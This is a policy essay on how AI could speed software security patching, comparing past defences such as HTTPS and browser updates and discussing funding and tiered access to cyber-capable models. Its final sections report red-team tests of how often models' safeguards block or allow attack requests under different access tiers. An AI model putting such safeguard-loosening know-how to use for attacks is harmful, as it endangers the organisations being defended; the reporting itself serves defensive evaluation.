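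The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by using AI for review as well.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People who think AI can do the integration work could reasonably cite this as evidence. Reviewers' time was the scarce complement, and AI supplied a substitute within months. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, and its developers weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix.

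But these measures only detect faults that somebody notices fairly soon. The EDK II flaw went unnoticed for 18 years, so they would have missed it. We don't know whether the AI reviewers are as good as people at spotting security flaws. If they are worse, the company may be adding flaws faster than before while looking just as successful by these measures.

The benefits also varied with the age of the code. Using AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. The result fits the American factory data, where the oldest plants lost most from adopting AI. Organisations whose oldest software most needs repair may therefore benefit less from AI.

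### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180% more changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

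Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage of production combines work from the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing reviewers. For a single stage where both inputs matter equally (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), the formula is:

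$$Y = \left(\frac{X^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

$X$ is the work arriving at the stage, $H$ is the human effort available there, and $Y$ is the finished work. All three start at 1. If AI doubles the code arriving for review and nothing else changes, finished work rises 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and more code alone can't raise it beyond that. But if AI doubles the code and also adds the equivalent of 50% more reviewer effort, so that $H$ is 1.5, finished work rises 68%.

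So a lot depends on whether AI can raise $H$ as well as $X$. The estimate of 0.25 describes how developers worked with the tools available up to 2026, when people still did most of the later stages. We can't infer from it what happens once AI takes over those stages too, as it had begun to do at the company He and colleagues studied.

Counting releases can also miss security improvements. A supplier can put hundreds of fixes into one release, as Microsoft does every month, and so protect its customers better without releasing more often. The 30% figure may therefore understate how much repair work AI has made possible.

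The evidence from users is less encouraging. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps than before on four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them.

### Permission, liability and old scanners

Some complementary investment is cognitive work, such as reading code or writing a procedure, which an AI can do if it is capable enough and has the right information. The rest consists of permission, legal responsibility, trust, physical equipment and experience with live systems, none of which a more capable model automatically provides. The table applies this distinction to the hospital that has to patch its X-ray software.

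| What the hospital needs | What AI could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A list of affected machines | A comparison of network records and purchase orders | Access to those records, and someone to find the scanner that is switched off |
| A repaired program | A patch or a full translation | The agreement of the supplier that owns the code |
| A tested fix | A copy of the system and automated tests | Faults that appear only with real equipment |
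| An interruption to the service | The time that would disturb fewest patients | Permission from someone with the authority to give it |
| Someone who answers for mistakes | A record of every step it took | Legal responsibility and money for compensation |
| A replacement for an obsolete scanner | A comparison of models and prices | A budget, a delivery and an installer |

The DARPA finalists ran into the second kind of obstacle as soon as they approached companies that run critical infrastructure. Theori, which placed third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them by spring 2026. Some operators didn't see how the tools would work in their environment, and others thought their own security staff were enough. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the biggest limitation so far was getting the necessary permissions. Because he was trying to sign these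 companies up, some may have blamed their approval process to avoid telling him they doubted the product. Still, most of these companies weren't using the tools, even though the tools already worked and several were free.

Trail of Bits, the runner-up, had more success with medical devices, working with the US Department of Health and Human Services. It fixed many flaws, and credited this to close partnerships with healthcare providers and their suppliers. It also had to build an entirely new system, because device makers often supply software in a form that only machines are meant to read.

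AI can still reduce some of the non-cognitive obstacles. The head of radiology might refuse an untested patch that could stop scans for an afternoon, but agree to one that has run for a week on an exact copy of the system and needs only a one-minute restart. Trust can also grow with experience. The company that doubled its output eventually let automated tools approve some changes on their own. But a better model can't shorten the wait for a hospital that wants to see a year of safe automatic patching before it trusts the tools.

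How much time AI could save the hospital depends on how much of its 43 days is cognitive work and how much is waiting for permission. If 33 days are cognitive work and AI does it in one, the hospital finishes in 11 days. If only ten are cognitive work, it still needs 34. Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown. But if fixed patching schedules cause a lot of the delay, as Qualys's data suggested, much of the waiting is for permission.

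### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will be put to use slowly. They distinguish four stages: progress in AI models, the building of useful products, people's adoption of those products, and reorganisation around them. They think people and institutions limit the speed of the last two stages, so AI's economic effects will take decades. They expect particularly slow progress where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have good reason to be careful and regulators require it.

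One reply is that AI doesn't have to spread widely to have large effects. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI companies first automate their own research, which needs the cooperation of very few organisations, and the resulting systems then transform everything else. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, responded directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that people in careful professions such as medicine were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to change.

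The first reply matters less for security than for AI research. A laboratory that automates its own work might produce much better tools for finding and repairing flaws, but it still can't restart the hospital's server. The outlook would change if its models became so reliable and cheap that suppliers and insurers began to demand automatic patching, though negotiating this would take some time.

History gives the fast view some support. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer ones sooner. This suggests that AI is unlikely to take as long as electricity did. But Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get a technology and falling further behind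 in how intensively they use it, so a technology can arrive quickly in a country and still change little there.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions by American developers on GitHub. That is fast adoption, since hardly anyone used AI for programming before 2022. But a developer can start using an AI tool without asking anyone else to change how they work, and will usually benefit. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that organisations may see no gain even when their staff do, for example if managers set AI policy without hearing from the people who use the tools, or keep rewarding work that AI doesn't help with.

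Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 40% of American adults said they had used generative AI, but which implied that AI was assisting with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures come from 2024, and use at some companies is now far heavier. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. So intensive use can spread through a whole company in less than two years, at least where the work is on software the company owns.

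That company is a much better guide than a nineteenth-century textile mill to how quickly a software supplier might change. Even with unlimited budgets and a clear order from its leadership, it took ten months to double its output, and by then it had not decided how much of the code a person should read. A hospital that wanted AI to patch its servers would start with older systems and less money, and would have to persuade its suppliers as well as its own staff.

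## What has made defences spread quickly in the past?

Even a hospital with old servers probably has an encrypted website and browsers that update automatically. Earlier software defences like these are a closer comparison for defensive AI than factory motors, because they had to reach the same machines and busy staff that defensive AI must reach. Some spread within a few years, while others barely spread at all. Much of the difference seems to come from who had to do the integration work.

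### Free certificates for websites

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a website and its visitors, so nobody in between can read or change it. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a file in which an outside organisation confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site's name. Browsers have supported HTTPS since the mid-1990s, but only 39% of page loads used it before 2015, according to Let's Encrypt (2025). Getting a certificate was mostly a complicated manual job and often expensive, and many site owners didn't think they needed one.

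Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) opened in late 2015. Its certificates are free, and a program on the site's server automatically requests one, completes a challenge to show that it controls the site, and installs the certificate. Each certificate lasts only 90 days, as Sophos explains, which gives site owners a good reason to let the program renew it rather than do so by hand about four times a year.

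Many site owners didn't have to set up the program either. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) report in *Let's Encrypt* that web server software, large hosting platforms and content delivery networks (companies that store copies of websites close to visitors) had built in support for it. A hosting company could set it up once and switch on encryption for thousands of customers. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, according to the paper's abstract.

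Encrypted page loads rose from 39% to over 80% worldwide in four years, according to ISRG's annual report (2019). A later ISRG review gives a rise from below 30% to around 80% in about five years, probably because it counts from an earlier date. The global share has stayed near 80% since then, although the US share is close to 95%. So even a free and automatic defence can stall before it reaches everyone.

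It is hard to say how much of the rise Let's Encrypt caused. Josh Aas, who runs ISRG, wrote in *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025) that it "can't claim all the credit". Browser makers were also starting to warn users about unencrypted sites. The warnings gave site owners a reason to want a certificate, and free certificates made the warnings fairer. Page loads are also a poor measure of what small sites did, because a few giant sites account for so many loads and have engineers who could have set up encryption anyway.

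The number of certificates is better evidence about small sites. In Conffab's *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*, a web developer recalled running websites for more than 20 years without HTTPS because certificates were expensive and painful to set up. This is one person's memory, but it fits the figures. Let's Encrypt probably mattered most to people who would never have set up certificates themselves.

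### Automatic updates

Browsers allow an unusually clean comparison because several once delivered fixes in different ways. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich measured how quickly users moved to a new release, using the version numbers that browsers send to Google's servers. Chrome installed updates silently, and 97% of its active users had the new version within three weeks. Firefox asked users to accept an update and reached 85%. Apple's Safari reached 53%. Opera, whose users had to download the browser and install it again, reached only 24%.

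The gap of 73 percentage points between Chrome and Opera is probably too large to be explained only by Chrome's users in 2009 being keener on new software, though they may have been. The less users had to do, the higher their browser ranked. The comparison also had an author at Google, whose browser, Chrome, came out best.

The browser maker does nearly all the integration work. It tests the update, distributes it and withdraws it if something breaks. The update reaches almost everyone in three weeks, while the median organisation takes 43 days to fully fix an exploited flaw. But browsers are easy to update because losing a tab only annoys the user, while a hospital that loses its scans has to send patients home.

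When one supplier updates every machine, a faulty update can break them all. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and some hospitals cancelled appointments. This risk gives organisations another reason to test updates before installing them on their servers.

The European Union wants more suppliers to take on this work. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, suppliers should be able to fix flaws through security updates, which should be automatic "where applicable" and separate from feature updates (*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024). The separation helps because some people refuse updates for fear that a familiar program will change. These requirements apply from 11 December 2027 (Sistany, *After Cheap Discovery*, 2026), so it is too early to know how many suppliers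 will comply or how often they will decide that automatic updates aren't applicable.

### New code in Android

Many serious flaws, including the one in EDK II, are memory-safety mistakes, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Bun's developers dealt with theirs by translating the whole program into Rust. Google instead left most of Android's old code alone and wrote more and more of the new code in safer languages. By Android 13, in 2022, about 21% of new native code (code in C, C++ or Rust) was in Rust, according to Google (2022).

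Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and from 223 a year to fewer than 50, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. In 2025 their share dropped below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Vander Stoep published that figure in November but expected the full-year figure to be very close.

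The approach works because new code has far more flaws than old code, as Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) points out. Suppose people find 100 memory flaws in each year's new code during its first year, 50 during its second, 25 during its third and so on. After many years, they find about 200 flaws a year in total. If all new code is then free of such flaws, the yearly total falls to 100, then 50, then 25, even if nobody rewrites any old code. Android's fall was slower because Google changed languages gradually.

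Google's own programmers did the work of switching to Rust, and phone owners didn't have to learn anything about it. Even for the programmers, the extra work may have been small. Google had to withdraw Rust changes a quarter as often as other changes, and reviewers spent 25% less time on them, according to The Hacker News (2025). These figures may overstate Rust's advantage if the best programmers took it up first or used it for easier tasks. Vander Stoep also reports that Rust code had a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as Android's C and C++ code. The exact ratio must be based on very few flaws in Rust code, but the difference would still be huge if there were a few more.

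The totals improved less than the shares did. The published figures imply about 290 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2019 and at most about 210 in 2024. The number of other kinds of flaw therefore seems to have risen from about 70 to perhaps 150. People may have been looking harder for these flaws, and Rust was not designed to prevent most of them.

AI could also weaken the case for leaving old code alone. Old code has fewer reported flaws partly because people have already fixed the ones they can find. A model that finds an 18-year-old flaw in firmware may find similar ones in old parts of Android, and reports of memory flaws could then rise again for a while. Safer new code would still help because it would contain fewer flaws for models to find later.

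### Deadlines for American agencies

Before 2015, American federal agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix dangerous flaws, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021). In May 2015 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 30 days of detection. The department scanned those systems itself, so it didn't have to rely on the agencies' own reports.

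The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the results in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020).

| Year ending in May | Fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2017 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2018 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2019 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

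The table has no figures from before the order. According to i360Gov, Chris Krebs, then the head of CISA, said in 2019 that the average had once been 149 days and credited the order with cutting it to 20. Better tools or more staff may also have helped, but such a large improvement so soon after a new deadline suggests that agencies could have moved faster before.

Officials blamed the fall in the last year on a 35-day government shutdown, when many of the people who fix flaws were on forced leave. If flaws arrived evenly through the year, the shutdown can explain only part of the fall. About 18% of the year's flaws would have been detected during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it. Even if agencies had missed the deadline for all of these, they would still have fixed about 70% of the year's flaws on time. The backlog after staff returned might account for some of the rest of the fall.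 Deadlines only speed up work that staff still have to do, while automatic certificate renewal continues without them.

A 2016 order went much worse. Agencies had 45 days to deal with urgent flaws in network equipment such as firewalls. Only half had finished within six months, and the work took two years, according to Smart Cities Dive, because agencies had to replace obsolete devices and change default settings. The department's scans also couldn't reach many of the devices, so it relied on the agencies' own reports, according to GAO.

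In 2021 CISA began publishing its catalogue of exploited flaws, with a deadline for fixing each. The deadlines bind only federal civilian agencies, but anyone can read the catalogue, so other organisations provide a comparison. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used the security firm Bitsight's scans of internet-facing machines and found that federal agencies fixed 63% more of these flaws on time than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6% on time and others fixed 34.2%.

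CISA's own figures also suggest that the deadlines had a real effect, although CISA didn't penalise agencies that missed them (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). The share of exploited flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more fell 72% at federal agencies, but 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*). If both groups had started at 20%, the agencies would have ended at about 6% and the others at about 14%. CISA doesn't give the starting levels, and agencies may differ from the others in budgets and staff. But two sources with different comparison groups now suggest the same effect.

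Evidence from other kinds of regulation is weaker. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications fixed critical flaws faster, and presumed that regulation was the reason. But Moody's found that healthcare organisations were often among the slower ones, so it isn't safe to assume that regulated sectors generally fix flaws faster.

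On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced its earlier rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) warned that AI might leave defenders less time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Agencies now sort flaws by whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. The deadline for fixing a flaw is 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next system upgrade for the least urgent (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the system fully, so there are no measurements of its effect yet.

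An early case shows how much work agencies have to do in three days. On 26 October CISA added two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, to its catalogue and gave agencies until 29 October to fix them. PHP is inside many other products, so agencies had to find those products, chase contractors and check for break-ins, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. Three days before the listing, CrowdStrike said it had seen attempts to exploit the flaws but no successes.

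The time limit for fixing a flaw can also start before anyone attacks. According to Sistany, it starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency's own monitoring records it, whichever comes first. This rule could encourage organisations to search less, since a flaw they haven't found has no deadline. Sistany argues that it can work for federal agencies because CISA had already required automatic reports from their systems and would notice if they stopped looking. No authority can similarly see what software vendors know about their own products.

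The directive may still affect some suppliers, because agencies have to review their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory by the same December deadline. A cloud provider that meets it can protect many agencies at once.

### DNSSEC, a defence that hardly spread

When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up which machine to contact. An attacker who forges the answer can send the visitor to a fake site. DNSSEC prevents this by having domain owners sign their records so that the resolver can check the signature. The current standard dates from 2005, and the top of the naming system has been signed since 2010.

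In 2017 Taejoong Chung and colleagues found that only about 1% of names ending in .com, .net and .org used DNSSEC, and nearly a third of those lacked a record needed to check the signature. Of the resolvers they studied, 82% requested signatures, but only 12% checked them. If lookups were spread evenly across names and resolvers, fewer than one in 800 would have been both signed and checked.

Site owners and internet providers each had little reason to go first. An owner gains nothing from signing if the visitor's resolver doesn't check signatures, and a provider gains little from checking if hardly anyone signs. There is also a risk for both, because a faulty signature makes a site unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks, and customers may blame their provider.

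DNSSEC may also have spread slowly because people sensibly judged that its benefit was too small to be worth the trouble. HTTPS already protects visitors from many forged addresses, because the fake site usually can't show a valid certificate for the real name.

The Netherlands and Sweden are evidence that costs mattered as well. Their domains, .nl and .se, used the same standard as .com, but the organisations that run them offered the companies that sell the names discounts for signing them. By 2017 roughly half of the names had signatures. The sellers could sign thousands of names at once, and most owners didn't have to do anything.

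### Does the pattern hold?

| Defence | Reach | Who did most of the work | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 39% to over 80% of page loads in four years | Let's Encrypt, hosting companies and software makers | Growth is clear, but browser warnings came at the same time |
| Silent browser updates | 97% of active Chrome users in three weeks | Google | Large differences between browsers, though their users differed |
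| Rust in Android | Memory-safety share from 76% to under 20% in six years | Google's programmers | Good for new code, less clear for Android's total number of flaws |
| Federal deadlines | On-time fixes from 58% to 87% in a year, then down to 61% | Agencies' staff, with central scans | Two comparisons with other organisations, neither random |
| DNSSEC | About 1% of .com, .net and .org names after 12 years | Owners of names and internet providers | Discounts seem to have helped, but the benefit was also small |

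These defences took only years to spread once a supplier took over the integration work or, less reliably, once a rule forced it. But the wait before that could be long. Browsers supported HTTPS for about two decades before Let's Encrypt existed, which is as long as the delays in the history of computing, although the technology could have protected most websites much sooner. So these cases show that a long delay can end quickly, but not that security avoids the long delays seen in electrification.

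The 2016 order for network equipment is the clearest exception. It had a deadline and government backing, but still took 16 times as long as planned because the work included buying hardware. HTTPS stalled at about 80%, and the reasons are not clear from the figures. Both examples suggest that moving the work to a supplier or setting a deadline helps with ordinary cases but much less with difficult ones, which attackers may target next.

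Five cases can't show how often the pattern holds. Four of them are well known because they worked, and there may be many free, automatic security tools that nobody remembers because nobody used them. A fairer test would take every defence that suppliers or governments promoted in, say, 2010 and compare how far each had spread ten years later.

The successful suppliers also had a fairly uniform job, since one website's certificate is much like another's and Chrome is the same program on millions of computers. But the hospital's X-ray server has its own scanners, suppliers and maintenance window, so nobody can set up automatic patching for it once and copy that setup everywhere.

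Fixes for some flaws found by AI can already go out through the update systems these suppliers built. After Claude Mythos found flaws in Firefox, Mozilla could send the repairs to users through the browser's update system. That complementary investment was in place more than a decade before the model. The EDK II repair had no such system to deliver it to users.

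## What follows for relying on general models to bring defences?

A hospital with an old server can't count on an update system like Firefox's, so it needs much more than a better model. People who fund or regulate AI therefore disagree about how much defence general models will bring without further support. One view is that commercial demand for coding ability will supply the capability at no extra cost, and that buyers will integrate it. Another is that demand will supply the capability, but money should go to getting it adopted. A third is that somebody should fund narrow systems, each built for one defensive task.

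### Will the market do it?

Software companies pay for models that write, test and repair code. A model that does this well can also find security flaws, so defenders get much of what they need without anybody paying for it separately. They also have a reason to use it, because they lose money and customers when they are breached.

Hardly anyone thinks we can rely on general models alone to bring defences, but Anthropic has supplied some of the best evidence for that view. In its May update on Project Glasswing, it reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic expects such models eventually to let developers catch flaws before they release their code. But it warned that the period before then is risky, and it spends its own money on adoption.

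OpenAI's tests suggest that most of a model's security capability comes from general training. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further for security work. The specialised version was better at turning known flaws into working attacks, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. The general model scored higher on another test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks this is because the specialised version sometimes wrote shorter reports. The general model also did best on a harder attack-building test with a limit of 300 steps. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but it had no obvious reason to make its new product look worse than the old one.

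The claim that buyers will integrate the capability is weaker. Patients bear much of the harm from a break-in at a hospital, so even a well-informed hospital would spend too little on preventing one. Many trailing-edge organisations are in a similar position.

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt accept that the market will produce valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible. They find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important one forward by decades. But they think funders could speed up some applications by many months, or even years, if those applications earn little money, are hard to envision or face other obstacles. These gains are much shorter than the delays in electrification, but they could still matter a great deal if attackers are about to get the same models.

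### Paying for uptake

The case for spending on uptake is strongest if defenders have only a limited time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner points out that once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing centre can often run on a good gaming chip just a couple of years later. Keeping a particular hacking ability from criminals forever would therefore require ever more intrusive controls, which would work less and less well.

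Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She suggests using it to help infrastructure operators rework their security, to reward companies that build the best models into defensive products, and to plan for recovery after a major attack. She offers these ideas as a sketch, since she isn't a security expert. Governments and developers can also lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's release or by forecasting it earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

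We estimate that the buffer for Claude Mythos is about eight to 14 months, counting from Glasswing's launch in April 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). An organisation that takes 87 days to fix an exploited flaw could complete several rounds of patching in that time. But American agencies needed two years to carry out the 2016 order on network equipment, so a job like that would have to start before the model existed to finish in time.

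Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or that infrastructure operators may find change too hard, but she still prefers this approach to trying to restrict access indefinitely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also recommends more work on adaptation to complement controls on what AI systems can do. It uses "resilience" to mean the capacity to adapt. Funding that capacity is useful because a hospital that can patch quickly will benefit whichever flaw turns up next.

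Some money has started to go to adoption. Anthropic is offering American state and local governments up to $15 million in credits for its models, with hands-on support and weekly training (SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*). OpenAI has committed $1 billion to its Daybreak programme, mainly for front-line defenders with few resources (TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). A presidential order of 2 June directed federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools (S&P Global).

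These sums are hard to compare with the need, and a short-staffed town council might get more from the training and support than from the credits. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the American government has also cut the staff and funding of CISA, the agency whose deadlines and scans seem to have sped up patching.

One objection to funding adoption is that AI may soon do much of the integration work itself. Forethought makes the general point that people can sometimes leave a job until AI can do it cheaply. A hospital that pays consultants for a year to list its machines might regret it if an AI agent can compile the list next year. But money spent on things AI can't supply, such as a spare server, is less likely to be wasted. The list may also be worth paying for now if the hospital is likely to be attacked before such an agent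 is available.

### Should defence have its own narrow systems?

The third position has fewer clear advocates. DARPA acted on a version of it by funding a contest for systems built only to find and repair flaws, although the contestants used general models inside them. Forethought also comes close to it by proposing that people speed up particular protective applications, including tools for information security and for detecting pandemic pathogens, but those applications could run on a general model.

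Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to speed an application up:

- Collect training data for the task, and define tests that show whether a system does it well.
- Improve the software around a model, known as scaffolding, which lets it use tools or work through a task in stages.
- Persuade AI companies and governments to spend computing power on the application.
- Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, for example by making the tool easier to use or preparing institutions to adopt it.

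They argue that even a small gain could matter if it changes the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose attackers will be able to use a new tool in month 12 and the matching defence will be in place in month 13. Speeding up the defence by two months removes the exposure. If the defence would otherwise arrive in month 24, the same effort leaves ten months of exposure instead of 12. That is still useful, and might prevent more damage in total than in the first case, but attackers would still have the tool before the defence is in place.

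A narrow system can also go out of date. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends general investments, such as good datasets, over scaffolding built for one model, because AI methods may change. This is a reason against funding a special model for each defensive task. If next year's general model does the job better, the funder will have paid for a year's advantage at most, though the test data may still be useful.

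A more basic reason for doubt, from the history covered earlier, is that narrow tools need integration too. The American factories that lost productivity after adopting AI were mostly using tools far narrower than today's general models. A tool that only ranks the hospital's patches needs a list of the hospital's machines, and somebody still has to restart them.

A narrow tool is easier to approve. If it can only produce a ranked list of patches, a hospital can test it on past patches and compare the list with what its engineers would have chosen. An agent that can read every file and run commands could go wrong in far more ways, so a careful hospital would take longer to approve it. Banks' fraud checks may have spread partly because they were narrow enough to approve easily.

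That advantage shrinks as the number of tools grows. Suppose the hospital needs six weeks to test and approve each narrow tool, while a general assistant takes 12 weeks to approve, plus two weeks for each job it is used for.

| Number of jobs | Narrow tools | One general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 3 | 18 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 5 | 30 weeks | 22 weeks |

With these invented numbers, narrow tools are quicker for one or two urgent jobs. The comparison leaves out upkeep, which would probably favour the single assistant, and the damage from a failure, which would favour the narrow tools.

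A company can get some of both advantages by putting a general model inside a narrow product. In August 2026 Anthropic began working with security companies to build Claude Mythos 5 into tools that defenders already use. The customer receives a particular result, such as a list of suggested patches, and can't ask the model for anything else (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). This limit makes misuse harder and gives the hospital less to check. Lathes with built-in motors helped factories in a similar way, because the toolmaker had already done part of the factory's redesign.

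So the third position best supports narrow products, and building a separate model for each is much harder to justify. There may be exceptions, such as control equipment with no outside connection, which might need a small model that runs on site. A funder could check whether a restricted version of a general model would do before paying for a new one.

### Who should get the strongest models?

An organisation that is ready to integrate a model still can't do so unless the developer gives it access. Differential access is a strategy for sharing AI security capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. It has three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

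Under "Promote Access", which covers lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens a model to nearly everyone and encourages defenders to use it. Under "Manage Access", the developer checks who users are and gives trusted ones more access. Under "Deny by Default", which covers the most dangerous capabilities, only a few vetted defenders get access, or the developer or a government uses the model on their behalf. Some defenders should benefit even then, because attackers may otherwise steal or build a similar model while defenders have nothing to match it. The strategy's proponents call this an "offensive overhang".

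The strategy also sorts defenders by how much others depend on them and how well they could use AI. Keystone Defenders, such as Microsoft and the big cloud companies, score high on both. Low-Maturity Critical Actors, such as many power and water companies, provide essential services but lack the staff or systems to adopt AI. Force Multipliers, such as independent security researchers, are less critical but can help many others.

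Proponents expect the market to solve part of the adoption problem for Keystone Defenders, because these companies have valuable products and reputations to protect, though even they may move more slowly than attackers. The market does much less for the weak critical organisations, which often have decades-old control equipment, networks cut off from the internet, strict compliance rules and few AI specialists. Proponents therefore recommend reaching them through equipment makers, system integrators and outside security providers.

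This recommendation also avoids a conflict in the strategy. The strategy gives priority to organisations with poor defences, but it also advises developers to give advanced models only to organisations that meet basic security standards, because attackers could otherwise steal the access. A water company with poor defences could therefore be a priority but ineligible. An outside provider can hold the access for it, though the company still has to let the provider into its systems.

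Better flaw-finding may also not be what some of these organisations need. Proponents give five examples of cyberattacks on infrastructure and attribute all of them wholly or mostly to poor configuration. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the company's remote-access system didn't require a second proof of identity. Five chosen examples can't show how common such attacks are, but a tool that checks settings might protect a water company sooner than one that discovers new flaws.

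### Did access hold defenders back in 2026?

Glasswing began close to Deny by Default, with about 50 organisations. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported complaints from companies that had been left out. These companies supply operational technology, the computers that control pumps, turbines and other machinery. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in energy and healthcare. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, so a security firm's success could depend partly on the AI companies' choices.

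Defenders with an account could still run into refusals, because a model can't easily distinguish a security tester from a criminal. In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two levels. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer safeguards for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models. On OpenAI's set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% under its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, complied with 95.0%. Removing the outer safeguards made little difference because the general model itself still refused nearly all of these requests.

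In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams reduced safeguards on less powerful models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers:

- Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analysing malicious software and checking flaws. Security teams, small security firms and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply, and Anthropic aims to reply within days.
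- Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks. Only organisations can apply, and a review may take a few weeks.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the American government.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 at different levels of access on ten multi-stage attack exercises, with five attempts at each. Without special access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

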